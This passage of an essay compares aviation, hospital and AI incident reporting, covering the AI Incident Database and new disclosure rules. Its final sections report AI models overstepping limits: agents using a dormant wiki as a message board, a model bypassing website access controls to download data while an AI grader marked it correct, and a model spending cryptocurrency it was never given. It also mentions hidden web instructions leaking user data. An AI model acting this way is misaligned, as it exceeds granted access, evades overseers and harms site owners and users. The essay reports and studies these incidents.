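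Access was uneven too. PSA could see its own pilots' reports, but not the radar data. The Army did not belong to the sharing programme and did not routinely use the information that the FAA published, so probably no one there read the ASRS reports. Helicopter operators usually did not learn that their aircraft had set off an alarm in an airliner's cockpit. When one operator did find out, it changed its procedures. This is weak evidence that some of the encounters continued only because the people who could have prevented them did not know about them.

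Controllers in the airport's tower had already recognised the danger, so better access would not have solved everything. After a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, they formed a working group and proposed moving or closing the part of Route 4 beside the airport. They repeated the proposal in later years. Members recalled that senior FAA managers gave little explanation of why it was not adopted. The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground. FAA rules called for a yearly review of the chart, but the agency could not produce any record of one.

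The controllers had noticed the hazard, reported it, worked out its cause and proposed a specific change, but only the FAA could redraw the route. The FAA removed that section of the route on 14 March 2025, about six weeks after the collision and nearly twelve years after the near miss that had prompted the proposal.

### Discouraged reporting

Investigators heard conflicting accounts of whether tower staff felt free to report problems. Controllers said they were comfortable using ATSAP, and they had filed 520 reports related to the airport in about twelve and a half years. But a former quality control specialist, who worked at the tower from 2018 to January 2022, told the NTSB that losses of separation mostly went unreported. She said managers often discouraged reporting because it made the facility "look bad", and she described retaliation after she raised concerns. She contacted investigators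 only after retiring. Homendy testified that other FAA staff also feared retaliation, and that some would talk only because they had retired or soon would.

One former employee's account cannot establish how many events went unreported, but it suggests that the official counts were too low and that a confidential channel does not stop a supervisor in the same room from pressuring employees. This evidence did not concern ASRS, whose staff have no stake in a particular tower's reputation.

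The Army had almost the opposite problem. Investigators found that its pilots felt able to raise concerns with their superiors, yet pilots in the helicopter's brigade had filed no hazard reports in the previous year. Company safety officers did most of the paperwork, and the brigade's only full-time safety manager could spend just half his time on flying. Protection from punishment is not enough to produce reports. People also need a simple way to file them and some reason to think filing will help.

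The NTSB made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. They include a public database of close encounters, with an objective definition of "close", and prompt notice to everyone involved in an encounter. The notices may well matter more, because they would go to people who can change how they fly. FAA's *Timeline of Actions Since DCA Midair* records that the agency stopped controllers from relying on visual separation between helicopters and planes near the airport. But the hazard remains. On 4 August 2026 the presidential helicopter, Marine One, lost the required separation from an airliner about two miles north of the airport, according to JustHelicopters' *NTSB Preliminary Report*.

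### Did shared databases make flying safe?

Neither the collision nor the long safe period before it proves whether aviation's databases work. NASA says ASRS played a key part in the development of crew resource management, which trains crews to share tasks and challenge one another's mistakes. It also says ASRS contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity at critical stages of flight, and to the beginnings of the cockpit collision-avoidance system. NASA makes these claims in an anniversary newsletter, but they are plausible. It concedes in the same newsletter that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

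Aircraft and training also improved over the same decades. In the 1970s, for example, the FAA began requiring airliners to carry ground proximity warning systems, which sound an alarm when a plane is about to fly into terrain. These systems guard against the kind of crash that destroyed TWA 514, even if the crew has never heard of another airline's narrow escape.

These explanations are hard to separate, because reports may have helped regulators decide which rules and equipment were worth having. One possible test is whether accident rates fell faster after each country launched its confidential system (Britain in 1982, Canada in 1985, Japan in 1999 and China in 2004). If they did, the case for the databases would be stronger. But airlines in all these countries were buying safer aircraft over the same period, so even this comparison would be hard to interpret.

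There is good evidence that reports have led to particular fixes, and reasonable evidence that they informed some important rules. The evidence does not support giving databases most of the credit for safe flying, and anyone who copies only the database should expect a much smaller benefit.

### What health care copied from aviation

Health care has already tried a similar approach to incident reporting. In *The problem with incident reporting*, Macrae argues that hospitals misunderstood or missed much of what made reporting work in aviation, and sums up the problem as "we collect too much and do too little". At an airline, a report prompts an investigation by a safety team that is independent of line managers, and managers then have to account for the improvements they make. Hospitals built the forms, categories and databases without an equivalent tradition of investigation, and staff often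 reported to their own bosses and heard little back.

He also objects to treating more reports as a sign of success. Patient falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in one set of National Health Service (NHS) figures from England and Wales. He suggests that hospitals could count common falls in other ways and keep incident reporting for serious or unexpected events. If staff keep reporting the same kind of event, they are evidently willing to report, but their hospital isn't learning much.

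The NHS reporting system opened in 2003 and had collected over 4 million reports by the time of *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations*, about twice as many as ASRS received in its first 47 years. That article found a lack of evidence that care had become safer. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare* likewise notes that reviews have consistently found little evidence that incident reporting improves safety, and *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians* identifies doctors' lack of involvement as a critical weakness. Harm in hospitals is hard to measure, so the systems may have done some good that researchers could not detect. The same may be true of ASRS, but it can at least cite individual alerts and the changes that followed.

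Williams, Cooper and Carson-Stevens (2015) replied to Macrae in *Opportunities for incident reporting*. They agreed that simply seeking more reports was a mistake, but defended large-scale analysis. Their group had studied over 50,000 free-text reports from family doctors' practices and other primary care, and had developed a method for drawing lessons from them. In his *Author response* (2015), Macrae accepted that such work could reveal the causes of common events and help to set priorities, but maintained that in many places collecting and analysing data still distracted people from working together on improvements.

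Macrae is right about where the effort should go, but the Washington collision suggests that he overrates aviation. The FAA did not move Route 4, even though it had independent investigators, review committees and decades of practice, and its controllers had done the kind of collaborative work he recommends.

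## The AI Incident Database and who learns from it

McGregor started the AIID because he believed companies were repeating one another's mistakes with AI and had no common record to consult. A few individuals already kept lists of AI failures in Google Docs and on GitHub, but anyone planning a product had to page through the links to look for a similar case. McGregor wanted an archive where people could find out what can go wrong when someone deploys a particular system.

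McGregor took the idea of a shared, searchable archive from aviation and that of numbering every entry from CVE. His paper doesn't cite LLIS, although LLIS is the closer precedent in one respect. ASRS sends alerts to airport managers, but McGregor's intended users, like NASA's project managers, have to think of searching an archive before they make a decision. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), which McGregor co-wrote, also names aviation and computer security as precedents, along with environmental monitoring.

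### One number, many reports

Each AIID incident number identifies an event and links the articles that people have submitted about it. Incident 3, the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, had 18 reports by 2020. McGregor wanted several reports per incident because writers often disagree about what went wrong, and because more text gives a search more words to match. He also expected the number of reports to show how much an incident interested the public.

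Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the database held in March 2025. They found that one prolific submitter often supplies many of the reports on an incident. One such submitter told them they searched for more articles until new ones added nothing interesting or time ran out.

The AIID also differs from CVE in that it numbers events rather than flaws, so a single flaw can produce many entries. At least 41 of the incidents that Richards and colleagues studied were Tesla crashes, and press reports rarely contain enough technical detail to show whether two crashes had the same cause. Other cases are hard to count. In the Netherlands, an algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of childcare benefit fraud, and an editor could record this as one incident or as one for each family. The AIID has proposed grouping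 repeats of a known incident as "variants" when they involve the same cause, the same system and a similar harm.

McGregor left outsiders to classify incidents, for political as much as practical reasons. The database began as a project of the Partnership on AI, an organisation that technology companies fund and whose board includes companies and non-profits. One of its working groups had considered endorsing a Google dataset meant to reduce bias in image recognition, but members couldn't agree on whether anyone should be improving computer vision for use on people. A single official taxonomy, meaning a fixed set of categories for counting and comparing incidents, would have started many such arguments. The database instead lets any group add its own taxonomy. A charity might tag incidents by who was harmed and a consultancy by industry, and readers can filter by either.

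The drawback is that nobody has to classify every incident. Of more than 750 incidents, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 classified under a taxonomy of harms from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and 188 under a taxonomy of goals, methods and failures, which covers a system's purpose, its technology and the probable cause of its failure. The two groups may overlap. A reader who filtered by cause in 2024 would therefore have missed about three-quarters of the database, perhaps without realising it.

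The archive has since grown much faster than anyone could classify it by hand. Two editions of Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (both 2026) report that editors added 108 incident numbers between November 2025 and January 2026 and 148 between May and July 2026, when the numbering reached 1618. The AIID now also hosts taxonomies from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but Sidhu and colleagues found in July 2026 that nobody had applied any taxonomy to the full database.

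### From a search to a product decision

McGregor described four kinds of user, including product managers, engineers and researchers. A product manager designing a recommendation system for children would find that YouTube Kids had recommended unsuitable videos, and would add requirements to prevent this. An engineer working on a self-driving car would read that a camera system in China had publicly shamed a woman for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a bus. The engineer would then test the car on pictures of people. A researcher could count incidents involving the police.

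His most detailed example is a risk officer at a social network that is about to launch automatic translation. The officer searches for "translate" and gets 40 reports. Some describe how police arrested a man after his post saying "good morning" was translated as "attack them". The officer learns from the reports and analyses that no technical fix can rule out such an error, but that some practices reduce the risk, such as clearly labelling the text as a machine translation. The label then becomes a requirement for the new feature.

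This lesson would pass NASA's test of applicability. The officer still has to think of searching the AIID before the launch, pick out one case from 40 reports and persuade the product team. McGregor thought the database would help persuade colleagues, since they can't say they didn't know about an incident once they have received a link to it. But the lesson came from the articles. The AIID doesn't require anyone to write a recommendation, as NASA's committees had to, or to check years later whether the advice still holds. Translation software has improved a lot since 2020, so an officer who reads those reports today may get an outdated idea of how often it fails.

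### What the press reports leave out

Richards and colleagues accept that the AIID has fallen short of its original aim of helping developers avoid technical failures. Their main reason, taken from earlier critics, is that news stories seldom explain how a system worked or why it failed. They base this judgement on what the database contains and did not measure whether developers use it.

Most AI incidents have no equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board to investigate them. The first crash in which a self-driving vehicle killed a pedestrian was an exception because it was a transport accident, so official investigators published detailed reports. Those reports allowed Macrae, the critic of hospital incident reporting, to identify 24 sources of risk, some technical and others organisational or cultural.

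In 2023 the AIID's editors began tagging official responses from the organisations that had built or used the systems. Richards and colleagues found 163 reports tagged as responses, spread over 48 incidents, but 97% of them did not meet the AIID's own definition. Many recorded the reactions of victims, campaigners or legislators, and others quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist. Only five were official statements that companies had volunteered. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. Another came from the operator of a security robot that had collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. All five promised improvement, but Richards and colleagues wrote that they "communicated nothing about what was being learnt".

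The shortage of detail is worse for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own using tools such as web browsers. Suppose an agent sends a user's private data to a stranger. A web page may have contained hidden instructions, the developer may have failed to filter them out, or the agent may have misread the user's request. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools to tell these causes apart. Public databases rarely have any of this, because companies regard much of it as sensitive and don't have to share it. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep such records and give them to investigators on request.

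### A record of how institutions respond

Richards and colleagues think the same press reports are valuable for studying how people respond to AI incidents. A news story is a poor guide to why a model failed, but it can show fairly well what companies, victims, schools and legislators did next. By comparing similar incidents, a researcher can see which ones led to an apology, an investigation, a new law or no response at all.

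In one case, students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of female classmates. The 21 tagged responses cover the parents who organised, the school's promise to teach students about AI misuse, the police investigation and the calls for legislation. A legislator drafting a law on such images could learn, for example, that the police struggled because they had not recovered any of the pictures, which some students and staff had reportedly seen in private group chats.

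The broader patterns are less certain. Richards and colleagues report that knowing who was responsible did not lead to more accountability. The same organisation had built and deployed the system in almost 45% of all incidents but in only 33% of those with a response. Incidents in which both the developer and the deployer were unknown, most of them involving deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of incidents with a response. The finding is weaker than it seems because an unknown developer can't issue a statement. The responses in those cases came from other people, so the comparison partly reflects how editors used the tag.

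They also suggest, tentatively, that organisations get better treatment than individuals. After Tay caused offence, Microsoft published a blog post, but when one of its systems harmed another organisation, it opened an official investigation within a month. There were only 48 incidents, which journalists and then submitters had selected, so this contrast can't establish much.

### Do developers consult it?

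In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied software developers who build products on models that others have trained, a group much like McGregor's engineers. They analysed 16 interviews, surveyed 86 practitioners and compared the results with 874 AIID incidents. They did not measure how often developers consult the AIID, but their summary lists 15 practices that interviewees described, from filtering a model's output to talking to the legal team, and none is looking up past incidents. The interviewers asked open questions about how interviewees dealt with possible failures, so this is some evidence that few of them used incident databases, though 16 people is a small sample.

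The study suggests that developers could learn from the AIID. Users' irresponsible or unintended use of software played a part in 31% of the incidents, yet survey respondents rated it the least important of eight concerns. They still gave it 4.21 out of 5, however, and the AIID's sample of incidents is far from representative. One interviewee admitted to dealing with "the problems that I see" but not with unexpected ones. A record of problems that other people didn't expect should be most useful to a developer in that position.

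The AI Incident Database said in a post that its user numbers kept growing in 2025 without any advertising, but these numbers have the same weakness as LLIS's visitor counts. It also complained that a Google search for its address returned a first page full of other companies' advertisements. Those companies presumably think that some visitors have AI risks to manage and money to spend on them, which is weak evidence that McGregor's risk officers use the site.

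The evidence is much better for his fourth group, the researchers. Richards and colleagues cite papers that used AIID incidents to study software bugs, the monitoring of AI systems and threats to AI systems. They also cite a study of an undergraduate machine learning course, which found that working with the database improved students' understanding of AI harms and made the problem seem more urgent to them. Some of those students will presumably become developers, so the database may eventually influence products through them.

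### Matching incidents to planned systems

*Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes a newer method meant to spare risk officers the search for relevant incidents. The method comes from Trustible, a company that sells AI governance software and sponsors the AIID. The paper starts from a limit to the comparison with CVE. A flaw in ordinary code exists whether or not anyone exploits it, but a hiring model that reproduces the bias in its training data may be working as designed, and does harm only when an employer uses it to choose people. A list of defective products would therefore miss much of the danger.

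Matching by product name fails for a similar reason. A popular chatbot may have dozens of incidents, most of them irrelevant to a particular company's plans, while the most relevant incident may involve a competitor's product. The method compares what the systems are for:

1. For each incident, a generative AI model writes a short statement of the system's purpose, as someone might have written it before the launch.
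2. For each system that a company plans to use, a model writes a similar statement from the company's inventory of AI projects, and leaves out details such as data handling and approvals.
3. Software turns each statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Statements with similar meanings get similar lists, even if they share few words.
4. The software measures how close each planned system's embedding is to those of the incidents, and brings up the closest ones.

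The first two steps matter because they avoid directly comparing two very different kinds of text. Incident reports mainly describe what went wrong, while project documents describe what somebody hopes to do. With the rewritten statements, a company planning to introduce a coding assistant could receive a report of an incident in which a different assistant produced unlicensed code.

In the invented hospital example, Northfield could receive the St Anne's case without searching for it, even if an editor had filed it under "text-generation error", because both hospitals' tools draft summaries for family doctors. But if the entry didn't mention scanned attachments, Northfield would learn that such tools sometimes fail, but not what to test. Matching by purpose can also miss the connection between systems that share a component. A speech recogniser that invents sentences is dangerous in both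 a courtroom and a clinic, but the systems using it in those places have quite different purposes.

Kornilova and colleagues point out two other limits. The AIID mostly contains events that attracted journalists or academics, so a company that gets no matches can't conclude that its plan is safe. The AI model may also misdescribe a system's purpose. They don't report how often the matches were relevant or whether any company changed a plan because of one. Kornilova is Trustible's director of machine learning, and although the post states that Trustible did not pay for it, an independent test would be useful. Still, the method addresses the weakness that Weber and colleagues found in passive lessons databases, and it needs much less manual work than their planning software did.

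### Reports from the developers themselves

Developers often have the facts that journalists never had and that better matching can't supply. Several governments now require developers to report their worst incidents, and OpenAI has begun to publish reports voluntarily.

| Source | What it covers | Deadline | Who receives the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, which involve actual harm | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authorities |
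| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious cybersecurity breaches; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 5 days for a breach, 15 for other harm | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in urgent cases |
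| OpenAI's voluntary framework | Misaligned behaviour, whether or not it did harm | 6 or 12 business days; longer for complex cases | The public |

New York's RAISE Act now uses SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. An earlier version required at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least a billion dollars in damage, so the new definition covers far smaller events.

Regulators may learn a great deal from these laws, but it is less clear that other developers will learn anything. Reports under the EU code don't go to the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Under SB 53, what engineers at rival companies learn will depend on what the Office of Emergency Services releases. Confidentiality may make companies franker, since competitors and litigants can't read their reports. ASRS shows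 that an agency can protect its sources and still warn everyone else, but it employs expert analysts to do so.

The laws also leave out most near misses. In one recent case, OpenAI's agents used a dormant German wiki as a message board. The Next Web notes that this does not fit cleanly into any of the EU code's categories, although another developer would surely want to know about it.

OpenAI promised a disclosure process after that incident, which others had reported before OpenAI did. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI released with six reports on 16 September 2026, covers models that behave in ways their developer did not intend. Fried and Sabin (2026) explain in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a case for the safety and alignment teams to review. Employees who think the reviewers were wrong to keep a case private can appeal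 to senior leadership.

OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, an internal model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its written reasoning included several doubts about whether this was ethical. The AI model grading its work did not consistently object and marked some of the answers correct. Giving credit for such answers can train a model to break in again. OpenAI says it has since cut off models' access to the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its grading and extended its monitoring.

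Other developers can learn from the report because it includes some of the reasoning that Ezell and colleagues said public databases lacked, and it describes precautions that other companies could copy. It is far more useful to an engineer than a news story saying that an AI had gone rogue.

But the framework leaves OpenAI free to keep cases hidden, as Forlini (2026) points out in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. Staff also report problems to their own employer, as in the hospitals that Macrae criticised. The deadlines don't help with incidents that nobody has noticed. The four cases that OpenAI added in October all dated from June, and it had not known about three of them until August or September. In one of those three, a model had spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had never given it. Until OpenAI found out, a rival whose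 models were doing the same thing could not have learned about it from OpenAI.
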